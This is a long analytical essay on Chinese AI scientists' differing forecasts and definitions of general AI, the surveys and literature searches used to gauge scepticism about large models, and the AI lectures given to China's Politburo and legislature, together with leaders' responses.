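### Forecasts without a year, and a year without a forecaster

Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, spoke in December 2024 about a coming "singularity", usually meaning the point after which AI improves too fast to predict what follows. TMTPost's *Multimodal Large Models on the Horizon, and the AGI Singularity Is Approaching* (2024) reports that he expected a breakthrough in models that handle text, pictures and sound together, and that he thought this would bring the singularity closer. He gave no year.

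He had been more specific about business at the same conference a year earlier, when he predicted that large-scale commercial use of generative AI might come within eighteen months to two years. By December 2024 he could point to American software firms making money from it, though he said China's market for business software was still very small.

The date Huang Tiejun gave in June 2026 was for robots. Asked how far away a general robot brain was, he told 智东西 that there was no end point, because the demands on a brain are endless. But he thought that in two or three years engineers might build a robot that matched people at everyday work, with the common sense of someone who does a physical job rather than the abilities of a scientist. The article presents this as a fairly clear timetable, but Huang called the task very difficult and said only that success was possible.

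He also wanted such a robot to be as sensitive and efficient as a person. A human eye can notice a faint flash in the dark without the brain processing a million-pixel image thirty times a second. He thought a world model that covered everything from atoms and proteins to social interactions would take much longer.

Huang had already said early in 2026 that general AI exists "to a certain extent". The June forecast concerns a different ability, so it doesn't revise that statement. But a journalist reporting when Huang expects general AI could cite either one, and the two dates would be two or three years apart.

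Tang Jie told Zhipu's staff in an internal letter that the company would keep making strategic investments for the next two years, aiming at the next technical high ground of AGI, according to 聯合新聞網's *下一代AI戰場／「超越工業革命」 美中競逐AGI*. This is a timetable for spending, and the company could still expect AGI to take much longer.

In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation discussed general AI and superintelligence but gave no date for either. He argued that it was better to slow down and lay a solid foundation for safety. He described general AI as an information-processing tool that generalises well and approaches or reaches human intelligence. He said superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and resemble a living being.

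Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) is a commentary on BIGAI's approach and a Shanghai business incubator that the institute helped to launch. An AI-generated digest on the same page mentions a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2030, led by Shanghai start-ups and in a form unlike current models. The digest doesn't attribute this prediction to Zhu Songchun, so it shouldn't be quoted as his forecast. The prediction may come from the commentary's author or someone at the incubator, or the summarising program may have garbled the text.

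Zhu also has a reason to avoid dates. In a July 2026 speech carried by Sina, he described the promise that general AI is close as a marketing story that keeps money flowing into large models. He recalled that people had first said general AI would take a million graphics processors, and later ten million.

| Speaker and post | Date of statement | Forecast | Definition used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
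| Zhang Yaqin, dean, Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Probably 2024 | Ten or even twenty years | "True" general AI, not defined further | Tsinghua AIR |
| Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman, BAAI | December 2024 | Singularity coming closer, no year | None given | TMTPost |
| Huang Tiejun, chairman, BAAI | Early 2026 | Already here "to a certain extent" | Doing a wide variety of tasks as people do | Interview translated by Geopolitechs |
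| Huang Tiejun | June 2026 | Two or three years, for robots only | A person's everyday level at physical work | 智东西 |
| Zeng Yi, laboratory director, Institute of Automation | February 2026 | No date | A tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence | China Daily |
| Tang Jie, Tsinghua professor and founder of Zhipu | Summer 2026 | Two years of investment, no arrival date | None; in January he said nobody could define AGI exactly | 聯合新聞網 |
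| Zhu Songchun, head of BIGAI | May 2026 | 2030, but not attributed to him | AGI "unlike current models" | Caixin |

The table does not include everything these people have said, and it leaves out Zhou Bowen and Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, either of whom may have given a date. Zhang Yaqin's forecast is the only entry that gives a number of years for general AI itself and has a known speaker. His range is so wide that nobody could show before 2044 that it was too early.

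### One system, two verdicts

The definitions matter more than the table suggests. Suppose an engineer tries a system on a hundred jobs, such as translating a contract, reading an X-ray, planning a bus timetable and teaching fractions. It does ninety-five of them as well as a competent person, but it does nothing without an instruction, even if a fire starts next to it.

Huang would call this system general despite its lack of initiative, because ninety-five such different jobs are a wide variety. He told 智东西 that until AI becomes self-aware, a person will have to raise the problem, but that if the person doesn't know how to solve it and the AI does, the solution counts as the AI's. He therefore separates choosing a problem from solving it, and his looser definition of general AI requires only the ability to solve it.

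Zhu would say no, because he requires a general AI to generate its own tasks and to be driven by values. The system doesn't generate its own tasks, and it appears to place no value on whether the building burns down. Zhu's answer would be the same even if the engineer improved the system until it could do all hundred jobs.

The two men could watch the same trials, accept every score, and still disagree about whether general AI had arrived, because they define it differently. If a survey asked them for a date without defining the term, their answers would be far apart, and much of the gap would come from their definitions rather than from different expectations about the future.

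In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, a group of philosophers, linguists and AI researchers sided with Huang, arguing that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců*. They say that even a system that only answered questions, like the oracle at Delphi, would be intelligent if it gave the right answers, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

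That is convincing about intelligence but less so about general ability, because a lot of human work is noticing what needs doing. If the engineer's next job is "look after this hospital ward tonight", the system has to notice that a patient is breathing badly and make helping her its task. If it can't, it has failed a job that someone set, which should count against it even in Huang's view. If it can, it generates its own tasks, at least within the job. Zhu and Huang would then disagree only about whether a general system must also decide for itself that looking after patients is worth doing.

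### Zeng Yi's survey of 2021

For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) surveyed Chinese opinion on strong AI between May and July 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They shared a 13-question online questionnaire on the messaging service WeChat, partly through groups of friends, and collected 1,032 valid answers. About 29% of the respondents, or roughly 300 people, were AI scholars or worked in AI development. Another 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% came from the humanities and social sciences, and 38% had other occupations.

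The researchers also invited 63 experts who held honours from BAAI or from one of three Chinese computing and automation societies. Huang, who then ran BAAI, took part in the early discussions and helped contact these organisations.

Zeng and Sun defined their terms strictly. Artificial general intelligence meant AI that adapts to challenges from its environment and completes every task people can. Superintelligence meant general AI that surpasses people in every respect, and "strong AI" covered both. The engineer's system above would not meet this definition of general intelligence, so respondents who accepted the definition were forecasting something closer to Zhu's idea of general AI than to Huang's. Zeng's 2026 description, a tool that "approaches or reaches" human intelligence, is easier to satisfy.

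More than 76% of the AI scholars and developers Zeng and Sun surveyed answered yes to "Do you think Strong AI can be achieved?", and other groups gave similar answers. When asked when they expected strong AI, respondents most often chose 2050, about thirty years after the survey. The second most popular choice was "after 2120".

Putting general AI and superintelligence under one name makes these dates harder to interpret. A respondent who expected general AI in 2040 and superintelligence in 2090 had no obviously correct answer.

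Zeng and Sun also report that about 89% of respondents expected strong AI either after 2120 or earlier. This total includes every dated option on the list, and "after 2120" has no upper limit, so 89% is the share who expected strong AI at any time, not by 2120. The other 11% or so did not choose a date, presumably in most cases because they thought strong AI would never happen.

Zeng and Sun compare this figure with a 2018 survey by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, which put AI scholars' 90% mark at about 2109. They suggest that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI later than their foreign colleagues do. This may be true, but the comparison can't support it, because the Chinese total doesn't correspond to any particular year.

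Two other results also show that people answer such questions loosely. Nearly 88% of the AI scholars and developers picked a date for strong AI, but the share who said it could be achieved was apparently more than ten points lower. Some seem to have given a date for something they didn't think was possible, or at least wouldn't call possible. Respondents could also skip questions, which may explain part of the gap.

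Zeng and Sun conclude that people who work in AI are more optimistic about strong AI than other people. But they also found that AI specialists and other scientists were more likely than humanities scholars and people in other jobs to say it would never arrive. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a survey of 2,000 members of the American public, had a similar result. The median estimate of the chance that such intelligence would exist by 2068 was 73% among those with a computer science or engineering degree and 88% among the rest. The comparison is loose, because the questions and definitions were different and only 195 of the Americans had such a degree, but both surveys suggest that technical people are not always more confident that strong AI will arrive.

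The honoured experts answered a more unusual question: which animal's level could autonomous AI reach by 2030 at most? By autonomous AI, the researchers meant AI that can adapt to challenges from its environment. The answers were modest:

| Highest level by 2030 | Share of honoured experts |
|---|---|
| Autonomous AI not achievable before 2030 | 27% |
| Fruit fly | 21% |
| Rat | 16% |
| Roundworm | 8% |
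| Zebrafish | 8% |
| Marmoset | 8% |
| Human | 5% |
| Impossible to achieve | 6% |

The 5% who answered "human" were only about three people. AI has since become far better at mathematics and programming than most people expected in 2021, but that doesn't prove the other experts wrong, because the question was about coping with an environment. If Huang's robots arrive on time, in 2028 or 2029, the three may prove right, at least about everyday physical work.

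In mid-2021, 68% of the respondents to Zeng's survey already thought that strong AI posed a risk to human existence, as did 72% of the honoured experts. This counts against Zhu's claim, in his July 2026 speech, that warnings of human extinction were to a considerable extent part of some AI start-ups' marketing, with Anthropic as the typical case. The start-ups had not yet released their chatbots when the survey was done, so advertising for them can hardly explain the respondents' views. Even so, 77% of respondents said that people should develop strong AI.

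None of this measures opinion among Chinese AI researchers precisely. People who choose to fill in a questionnaire about strong AI from a friend's feed are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Most respondents did not work in AI. Zeng and Sun also didn't ask whether larger models would lead to strong AI, so their results can't show whether Zhu or Huang has more support.

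### A survey that asked about scaling

ZDNet Korea reports that 76% of researchers in a March 2025 survey thought the current approach of making AI bigger was unlikely to reach human level. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an international society of researchers based in Washington, ran the survey.

This survey is much better evidence of scepticism than a collection of quotations, but it covers researchers in general. Researchers in China could be much more or much less sceptical than those in the United States, and the published share would not show it. The survey also predates the models of 2026, which may have changed some researchers' minds.

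According to EuroZprávy.cz, the researchers doubted that "mere" scaling of current approaches would be enough. Tang could agree with that, since he would keep building large models but also wants continual learning and a new architecture. So could someone who thinks large models need only a better memory. The 76% therefore can't all be counted as agreeing with Zhu, since many of them may expect general AI to come from a large model with additions.

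The essay in *Nature* suggests that researchers resist the claim that human-level AI has arrived partly because of inconsistent definitions, and partly because of commercial interests and fear of being replaced. The first explanation fits the disagreement between Zhu and Huang well. The other two are guesses about motives, and one could make similar guesses about people who sell large models or whose reputations depend on them.

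### What CSET's literature search can show

Hannas and colleagues looked for scepticism in Chinese research papers instead of surveying researchers. They searched CSET's collection of scholarly literature, in Chinese and English, for papers that mentioned both general AI and large language models. They limited the search to papers from 2021 or later whose authors were mainly Chinese, and found 35. A separate web search produced 43 more.

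The study's lead analyst rejected 15 of these 78 papers as off topic. A subject expert then reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on problems that stop large models from becoming general. The problems included poor reasoning, false statements, a lack of contact with the physical world and a lack of social intelligence. Some proposed remedies were modest, such as extra modules, while one paper was about a new kind of chip.

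Hannas and colleagues conclude from this search and earlier CSET work that "major elements" of China's AI community question whether large models can become general. The papers show that serious Chinese researchers work on the faults of large models, but they can't show how many researchers are sceptical, because the expert chose papers that address those faults.

Suppose Chinese researchers wrote 5,000 papers about large language models in those years. An expert looking for criticism could find the same 24 good examples whether 100 of the papers came from sceptics or 4,000 did, so the 24 examples don't show how common scepticism was. Dividing 24 by 63 doesn't show that 38% of the papers were sceptical either, because the 63 came from a search for particular words.

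CSET had been clearer about this limit in an earlier study of 850 Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022, which its analysts chose by hand as steps towards general AI. They wrote that the collection was not meant to represent Chinese AI research in general, and that they had left out thousands of papers on routine subjects such as self-driving cars. The selection did not weaken the study's main conclusion, that Chinese scientists were doing research relevant to general AI, because 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors are enough to establish it.

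Researchers can also work on a fault in large models without thinking it fatal. One of the 24 papers is about adapting large models by retraining only a small part of them, which is mainly useful to people who intend to keep using large models. Another, from 2021, is about controlling what a language model writes. Its authors include Tang and Yang Zhilin, and Yang later founded the large-model company Moonshot AI.

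Some of the 24 papers share an author, so they are not 24 independent opinions. Zhu is a named author of six and Zeng of two, and Zhang Yaqin, Tang and Xu Bo each have one. Hannas and colleagues say that these names add authenticity to the scientists' public statements. Zhu's years of research do suggest that he means what he says. But Hannas and colleagues had already quoted these five people's statements as evidence of doubt about large models, so adding their eleven papers counts the same people twice.

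## Lectures to the Politburo and the legislature

Chinese leaders can find out what AI researchers expect by asking one to lecture them. Between 2018 and 2025, four scientists gave lectures on AI, two to the Politburo and two to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Neither Zhu Songchun nor Huang Tiejun was among them.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Public record | Message on general AI |
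|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Gao Wen, Peking University | Politburo | Official summary | Unknown |
| Autumn 2018 | Tan Tieniu, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Standing Committee | Full text | Just starting, with a long way to go |
| 26 April 2024 | Sun Ninghui, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Standing Committee | Full text | Very challenging and controversial |
| 25 April 2025 | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University | Politburo | Official summary | Unknown |

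What the legislators heard is publicly available, but for the Politburo lectures, the fullest public account in both years was a report by the state news agency Xinhua, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. These reports deal almost entirely with what Xi Jinping said after the lecture.

### Gao Wen, October 2018

On 31 October 2018, the Politburo studied the current state of AI and its trends. No text of Gao's lecture is public, so his other work is the best available evidence of what he said.

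An anonymous ChinaTalk commentary on the study sessions mentions "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper Gao co-wrote in 2021. Since he was proposing countermeasures, Gao presumably thought general AI was possible and worth preparing for, but the title doesn't indicate when he expected it. He may also have started to worry about it only after the lecture, since by 2021 his Peng Cheng Laboratory was supporting large models.

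Tan's lecture is probably a better guide to what the Politburo heard, because Tan was also a senior scientist and spoke to another group of top officials in the same season, on much the same subject. This is still a guess, since two scientists can describe the same field very differently.

### Tan Tieniu: "a long way to go"

Tan was a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) contains an English translation of his lecture.

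He divided AI into two kinds. Specialised AI does one clearly defined job, and he said it had made great advances, such as AlphaGo's victory over a human Go champion. General AI, which he equated with "strong" AI, works across many fields, as the human brain does when it sees, judges, plans and learns. He said it was "still in its starting phase" and that research on it had "a long way to go", because current systems were very weak at abstraction and reasoning.

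Tan illustrated the distance with three phases of AI described by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In the first, people write the rules; in the second, programs learn statistical patterns from data; and in the third, programs adapt to new contexts by themselves. A first-phase program for sorting letters would follow rules about postcodes, and a second-phase program would learn from thousands of labelled envelopes. A third-phase program might work out where to deliver a letter addressed only to "the yellow house by the bridge". Tan told the legislators that AI was still in the second phase.

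He didn't expect deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to be enough in its form at the time. Engineers had to design each network, choose its purpose, and collect and label its training data by hand. He wanted systems that needed less human help, and cited AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. He also hoped for a phase of "biological enlightenment", in which discoveries about the brain would be turned into models that computers could run. His view was fairly close to that of Xu Bo and Pu Muming, who later argued for learning rules based on the brain.

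Tan did not mention large language models in the lecture. He mentioned OpenAI twice, once as co-publisher of a report on the misuse of AI and once as an organisation promoting friendly AI, which was a normal view of OpenAI in 2018. Huang now says that researchers have had a working path to general AI since that year. If he is right, Tan told the legislators that general AI was barely beginning in the same year that researchers first had a working path to it. Next-token prediction also removed much of the need for the manual labelling Tan complained about, because in ordinary text the next word is the label.

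Tan gave no date for general AI. He said it needed "medium- and long-term accumulation of theory and technology", and he criticised people who thought it could come very quickly. He also listed popular misconceptions, including that AI had already reached the level of a five-year-old child and that robots would rule the world within 30 years. BIGAI now makes the first of these claims about Tongtong, a much later system.

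He warned most strongly about hype. After AlphaGo's success, he said, local governments, companies and investors had rushed into AI without realistic plans, and some organisations had passed off their products as AI for improper gain. He blamed several of the field's past slumps on unrealistic goals and recommended setting goals in stages.

Tan still called all-round human-level intelligence the field's "grand ultimate goal" and noted that Microsoft had put more than 100 scientists into a laboratory for it. He also told the legislators that China was far behind, citing a search for high-quality papers on general intelligence, deep learning, brain-like intelligence and related subjects that found 1,325 from the United States and 248 from China. The search combined these subjects, so it doesn't measure the gap in general AI itself, but it supported his request for a national centre for basic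 AI research.

### Sun Ninghui and the arrival of large models

Sun works on computer architecture at the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology. He spoke to the Standing Committee on 26 April 2024, and the legislature's website published his text four days later, according to Geopolitechs. The blog post *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"* (2024) reprints the text in full.

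Sun's lecture centred on large models, which Tan's had not mentioned. Sun described them as the fourth stage in the history of intelligent computing. He explained that developers had trained ChatGPT to predict the next word, then trained it further with replies written by people and with reinforcement learning. He said such models "win by being big", in parameters, data and computing power.

He then told the legislators about scaling. He said that many models improve quickly once they pass a certain size, for reasons scientists still dispute. He also said that performance has a "log-linear" relationship with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power, so developers can keep improving a model by enlarging it. For parameters alone, the simplest version of this is

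P = a + b log₁₀ N

P is the model's performance, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in N adds b to P. If a model with one billion parameters scores 40 on a test and one with ten billion scores 50, a model with a hundred billion should score 60.

This formula has no threshold, so it doesn't explain the sudden improvement that Sun mentioned first, although he presented the two claims as one law. The formula is the more awkward of the two for China, because each further gain of ten points would take a model ten times larger than the last, and American export controls stop Chinese firms from buying the best chips.

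Sun named four frontiers for AI:

- Models that handle several senses, with sights and sounds turned into tokens like those of language.
- Video generation. He thought OpenAI's video model Sora had the basic features of a world model, since it could predict about a minute ahead, but that many problems remained.
- Embodied intelligence. Large models would produce the movement commands for robots and driverless cars.
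- Scientific research. If models could advance from inference to reasoning, they might acquire an imagination like Einstein's.

The first of these is the idea behind Huang's universal path. The Standing Committee therefore heard it from Sun nearly two years before the interview in which Huang declared that path open. Sun may not have got it from Huang, because many researchers were treating pictures as tokens by 2024. Huang never lectured to the legislature, but that doesn't mean his ideas never reached it.

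Sun discussed general AI last and called it extremely challenging and highly controversial. He described a 25-year bet between a philosopher and a neuroscientist over whether science would explain by 2023 how the brain produces consciousness. Six laboratories tested the two leading theories, but the results didn't fully fit either, and the philosopher won.

The story has little bearing on general AI. A footnote to Sun's text defines general AI as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence and can perceive, understand, learn, reason and adapt to different fields. That definition doesn't mention consciousness, so engineers could in principle meet it without anyone understanding consciousness. A legislator who remembered only the bet would have thought that general AI required advances in neuroscience first.

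Sun doubted that neuroscience was the place to start. He said that physicists understood large objects thoroughly before they turned to the quantum world. In his view, researchers use large models to study intelligence on the large scale, through data, and don't yet understand it well enough even there, so looking for answers directly in the nervous system is difficult. This is almost the opposite of Tan's hope for biological enlightenment. But Sun's footnote gives the aim of general AI research as a unified theory of intelligence, which is also BIGAI's stated aim, so Huang, Zhu and their supporters could each have found something to like in the lecture.

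He gave no date for general AI, but he predicted that America's lead in talent, algorithms, models, data and computing power would last a long time. Chinese chips were two to three generations behind. Nearly 20,000 people worked on software for Nvidia's chips, about twenty times the combined staff of all China's AI chip companies.

Because of this weakness, Sun advised China to help build open technical standards with the rest of the world, make computing as easy to use as water or electricity, and apply AI to manufacturing and medicine. All of that could be worth doing whether general AI arrives in five years or never, so his advice is very little indication of when he expected it.

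He spent much longer on the dangers of existing AI than on those of general AI. His examples were forged videos of politicians, invented news, fraud using cloned voices, Western political bias, and chatbots that collect sensitive data. He urged the legislators to speed up an AI law. He didn't mention the danger that people might lose control of a very capable system, which was the subject of Gao's 2021 title.

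The text of the lecture shows what one scientist told the legislators, but not how much of it they agreed with. The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership’s In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China’s AI Strategy* therefore went too far in calling it a "strategic manifesto" and a glimpse of the top leadership's thinking.

### Zheng Nanning, April 2025

*At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the official summary in Chinese and English. The session was on how to strengthen the development and supervision of AI. According to the summary, Zheng explained the subject and made "work recommendations", and the members listened attentively and held a discussion. The summary includes nothing else about his lecture.

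Zheng is an expert in computer vision who has also worked on robots and factory automation. According to ChinaTalk, from at least 2016 to 2021 he described AI as facing three big challenges: learning without a teacher, perceiving and understanding the world as people do, and acquiring self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its own situation and behaviour.

ChinaTalk thinks large language models have arguably met the first challenge, which is fair because they learn mostly from unlabelled text. It is less sure about the second but sees progress, for instance in programs that can pick out any object in a picture. Those programs are better evidence of perceiving than of understanding, since a program may outline a ladder perfectly without detecting that it is about to slip.

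Meeting the third challenge would take AI well beyond Huang's looser definition of general AI. If Zheng thinks a general system must meet all three, he probably expects general AI to take longer than Huang does. But he offered them as challenges for the whole field, so he might call a system general before it had emotions.

He has also promoted an idea he calls "intuitive intelligence", which aims to help machines cope with an uncertain physical world by understanding the meaning of what they perceive. If a ball rolls out between two parked cars, an experienced driver brakes before she sees a child, because she knows that a ball in the road usually means a child is nearby. A program that only detects objects would detect a small round object that can't damage the car.

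This is close to the physical common sense Zhu asks for, and in 2023 Zheng gave a talk on machine behaviour and embodied intelligence. That doesn't make him an opponent of large models, since one trained on enough driving data might learn to brake for the ball, as Huang would expect. Zheng has also said that scientists should neither exaggerate AI's progress nor keep changing the criteria when machines improve, so he doesn't seem to be firmly on either side.

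It is not known how much of this he told the Politburo. Half of his subject was supervision, so he may have spent the time on laws and safety testing. He has called AI a double-edged sword and wanted philosophers and lawyers to help deal with its risks.

### Three months of preparation

Hu Jintao set up the Politburo's study sessions in their present form soon after he became Party leader in 2002. ChinaTalk describes them as two-hour meetings that are mostly lecture. Party staff choose an expert and work with him until the lecture suits the leader's priorities. Speakers may have up to three dress rehearsals, and a professor who spoke on historical materialism in 2013 said he had prepared for more than three months.

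The Politburo has met for study roughly every six weeks under Xi, according to a translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). 人民网's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, a table on the website of the Party newspaper People's Daily, lists sixteen sessions between October 2022 and October 2024. At four of them, Politburo members spoke instead of an invited lecturer, although the CSET note says the Politburo always invites an outside expert. Of the twelve invited lecturers, seven came from Party, government or military bodies and their research institutes, and five from universities or a national laboratory.

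An academic lecturer such as Zheng was not unusual, but the Party could have asked someone from a ministry to explain AI instead. Its choice of a working scientist suggests some interest in the technology itself as well as in policy.

About a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have been about technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026).

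The two AI sessions each took place about two and a half years after a famous breakthrough, the first after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the second after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. ChinaTalk noticed the pattern and took it as a sign of how fast the Party's system reacts, although it misdated the Go match to November 2016. With only two cases, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 may have prompted the second session instead. Either way, the leaders seem to have asked for a lecture because AI had already caught their attention.

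### What Xi said in 2018 and 2025

After Gao's lecture in 2018, Xi compared AI to the lead goose of a flock because it pulls other industries along. He also called it a strategic technology and an important means of winning the initiative in global technological competition, according to 聯合新聞網.

In 2025 he used the same strategic language but was more specific. He wanted China to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, plan its computing centres as a whole, share data more openly and let companies lead innovation. His headline message included practical applications.

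Xi also admitted weaknesses in "basic theories and key core technologies". That sentence is in the Chinese text and in CSIS's translation, but CSET's translation omits it. Both translations include his later call for breakthroughs in basic theory.

Xi's call sounds more like Zhu, who puts basic theory first, than like Huang. But in the same speech Xi also asked for more computing power and data, as a believer in scaling would. In 2018, Tan had urged the legislators to strengthen basic research, and ChinaTalk found the same concern in Xi's remarks that year. Chinese policy has long sought better theory, and that goal doesn't commit anyone to Zhu's theory.

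Xi's remarks on risk changed more. In 2025 he said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks and called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk considers this more forward-looking than his 2018 remarks. He also said AI could be an "international public good" and promised to help developing countries.

Xi's 2025 remarks, as published, don't mention general AI, and neither do the 2018 remarks that 聯合新聞網 quotes. In 2025 he called for useful applications, Chinese chips and better warning of risks, but the published text doesn't include his view on whether large models could become general.

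### Whether the lectures changed anything

Xi's published remarks contain no evidence that Zheng's lecture changed his mind. They do not mention machines that learn without a teacher, intuitive intelligence or self-awareness, ideas that were typical of Zheng and would have been new for Xi. The two agreed that China needs both basic research and applications, and that AI brings dangers as well as benefits, but Xi had held these views before the lecture.

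The new parts of Xi's remarks have other possible sources. ChinaTalk compares his words on early warning with documents that a new Chinese AI safety association had recently handed out at an international summit in Paris. One of them proposed warning thresholds for AI that might threaten human existence. ChinaTalk also suggests that Xi may have taken the phrase "international public good" from Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has lectured to the Politburo three times and was lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good". Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, however, so if Xue did influence him here, it was more in wording than in substance.

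The scientists also repeat the leader's words. Sun opened his 2024 lecture by quoting Xi on AI as a driving force for leaps in science, better industry and higher productivity. Xi had used almost the same wording in 2018, after Gao spoke. Sun also advised favouring the "real economy" of factories over the "virtual economy". Tan had reminded the legislators in 2018 that Xi's report to the last Party congress called for AI to merge with the real economy. Sun was therefore repeating official policy, though he may have sincerely believed in it.

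Xi is unlikely to hear anything surprising on the day, because after three months of preparation and several rehearsals his staff know what the speaker will say and can draft his remarks to match. But a scientist who spends weeks explaining AI to the people who write those remarks could teach them a lot, and some of it might end up in the final text. Outsiders couldn't detect this from the summary, because they don't have the early drafts. Zheng's work recommendations are also secret, so Xi may have adopted some of them without anyone outside knowing.

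The lecture could also inform other Politburo members even if it didn't affect Xi. A member who runs a province may know little about AI and take a professor's word for what it can do. But for most officials, Xi's message is the one that counts. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes provincial leaders hurrying to show agreement with his priorities after the 2025 session, though most of them hadn't heard Zheng.

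ChinaTalk argues that the Party chooses speakers who will say what Xi expects. Zheng fits this well. He works on computer vision, which the Chinese state uses for surveillance, and on industrial robots, which it hopes will modernise its factories. He also helped to create one of China's first AI degree courses, and training talent is another of Xi's priorities. The choice of Zheng is good evidence that Xi cares about these things, though perhaps weaker evidence that the lecture influenced his opinions.

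But the choice is weak evidence of what he expects from general AI. A leader could want to hear from an expert on robots and vision whether he thought general AI was five years away or fifty. Party staff may also have picked Zheng because he was senior, trustworthy and good at explaining things.

The commentary goes further and compares Gao and Zheng to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientists who warn about the technology's dangers, rather than to Yann LeCun, who is less worried. This is encouraging if true, but two speakers are too few to show a preference for scientists who warn about risks. If half of China's senior AI scientists had spoken publicly about risks, there would be a one-in-four chance that two picked at random both had. Gao's paper on general AI also appeared three years after his lecture, so it can't be why the Party invited him.

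It would be just as risky to conclude that the leaders reject Zhu's or Huang's views because neither man has lectured. Zhu didn't return to China full time until 2020, so the 2018 lectures tell us nothing about him. Suppose that 30 scientists were senior enough for the lectures of 2024 and 2025, and that the organisers drew two different names from a hat. The chance of missing both Zhu and Huang would be

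28/30 × 27/29 ≈ 0.87

Random selection would leave out two particular people 87% of the time, so their absence hardly needs a political explanation, even though the organisers don't choose people at random.

### Two sessions in 2026

By mid-July 2026 the Politburo had held only two sessions on AI, according to 聯合新聞網. At a related session on 30 January, Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, lectured on industries of the future. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* reports that Xi asked for a scientific evaluation of technical routes and better strategic foresight about frontier technologies. He also told officials at every level to learn more frontier science.

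Twelve days later Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, briefed the cabinet at a State Council study session led by Premier Li Qiang, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). Vice-premiers Ding Xuexiang and Zhang Guoqing joined the discussion. Zhou has a public position on general AI, but no account of the session records whether he told the ministers what he thinks today's models lack.

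etnet's *李強：全面推進人工智能科技創新、產業發展和賦能應用* (2026) has a fuller version of Li's remarks. The session's theme was "AI Plus", the government's programme for using AI throughout the economy, and most of what Li said concerned applications, electricity, data and talent. He asked for better large models and, in the same sentence, for early planning of "new technologies and new paths".

Zhou would have welcomed the second request, since he thinks language models alone are far from enough. But Xi had already told the Politburo to evaluate different routes, so Li may simply have been passing on Xi's instructions. Asking for both better large models and other routes suggests that the government had not given up on large models but probably did not consider them the only path.

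In a speech to scientists on 8 July, quoted by 聯合新聞網, Xi named data, computing power and algorithms as AI's key elements. He also said that AI rests on theoretical breakthroughs in neuroscience, cognitive science, computing and mathematics. Huang could cite the first statement to support scaling, and Zeng Yi could cite the second to support copying the brain.

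## Scientists' proposals to the state and scientists in office

In March 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Zhu Songchun proposed that the Chinese state treat general AI as it had once treated the atomic bomb. He submitted the proposal to the CPPCC, the advisory body whose national committee he had just joined. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* contains translated press reports of his proposal and several others from that week.

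Zhu called general AI the "strategic high ground" of international scientific competition for the next ten to twenty years. That period refers to the competition and is not a forecast of when general AI will arrive. He compared general AI's influence on information technology to that of the atomic bomb, and wanted China to give it the standing that "two bombs, one satellite", the weapons and space programme, had under Mao. He proposed that the central government plan groups of research centres, companies and investment funds, all under Chinese control, to cover everything from research to industry.

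The case for urgency rested largely on American investment. Microsoft had put more than $3 billion into OpenAI and planned to add another $10 billion, and Zhu feared that China would fall further behind. This fear is hard to reconcile with his view that larger language models can't become general. If he is right, most of OpenAI's money was going into a dead end and did not put America further ahead in general AI. Zhu could reply that the money also buys chips and attracts talented people, who can move to a better approach later.

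Comparing general AI with the atomic bomb is good politics, because Chinese officials know the bomb programme as a national success. But when China's physicists started work, the Americans and the Soviets had already exploded nuclear weapons, so everyone knew a bomb was possible, and it would be obvious whether a test had worked. Zhu and Huang Tiejun disagree about what would count as general AI, and even about whether it already exists. A government that wanted a crash programme would first have to choose a definition, which would favour one scientist over another.

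Zhu was also competing for attention with three other proposals, all asking for help with large models, which he thinks will never become general. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, asked for a Chinese counterpart to the partnership of Microsoft and OpenAI. Liu Qingfeng, president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek and a delegate to the legislature, wanted public computing and data platforms for large models. Kou Gang, a professor of big data, proposed linking China's computing centres into one national network.

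### The race as a story

By January 2025 Zhu was warning about the way people talk about the race. He spoke at a Peking University forum on 11 January and gave an interview to Economic View, an outlet run by a state news agency. According to Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he said that general AI was a technological competition, but even more a struggle over confidence and over who controls the narrative. In his account, the American version of events works like this:

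1. Americans present data, computing power and chips as barriers that no other country can overcome.
2. People and companies elsewhere lose confidence, invest cautiously and innovate more slowly.
3. International capital flows to the United States and pays for more research there.
4. The technological gap widens, so the original claim looks more convincing.

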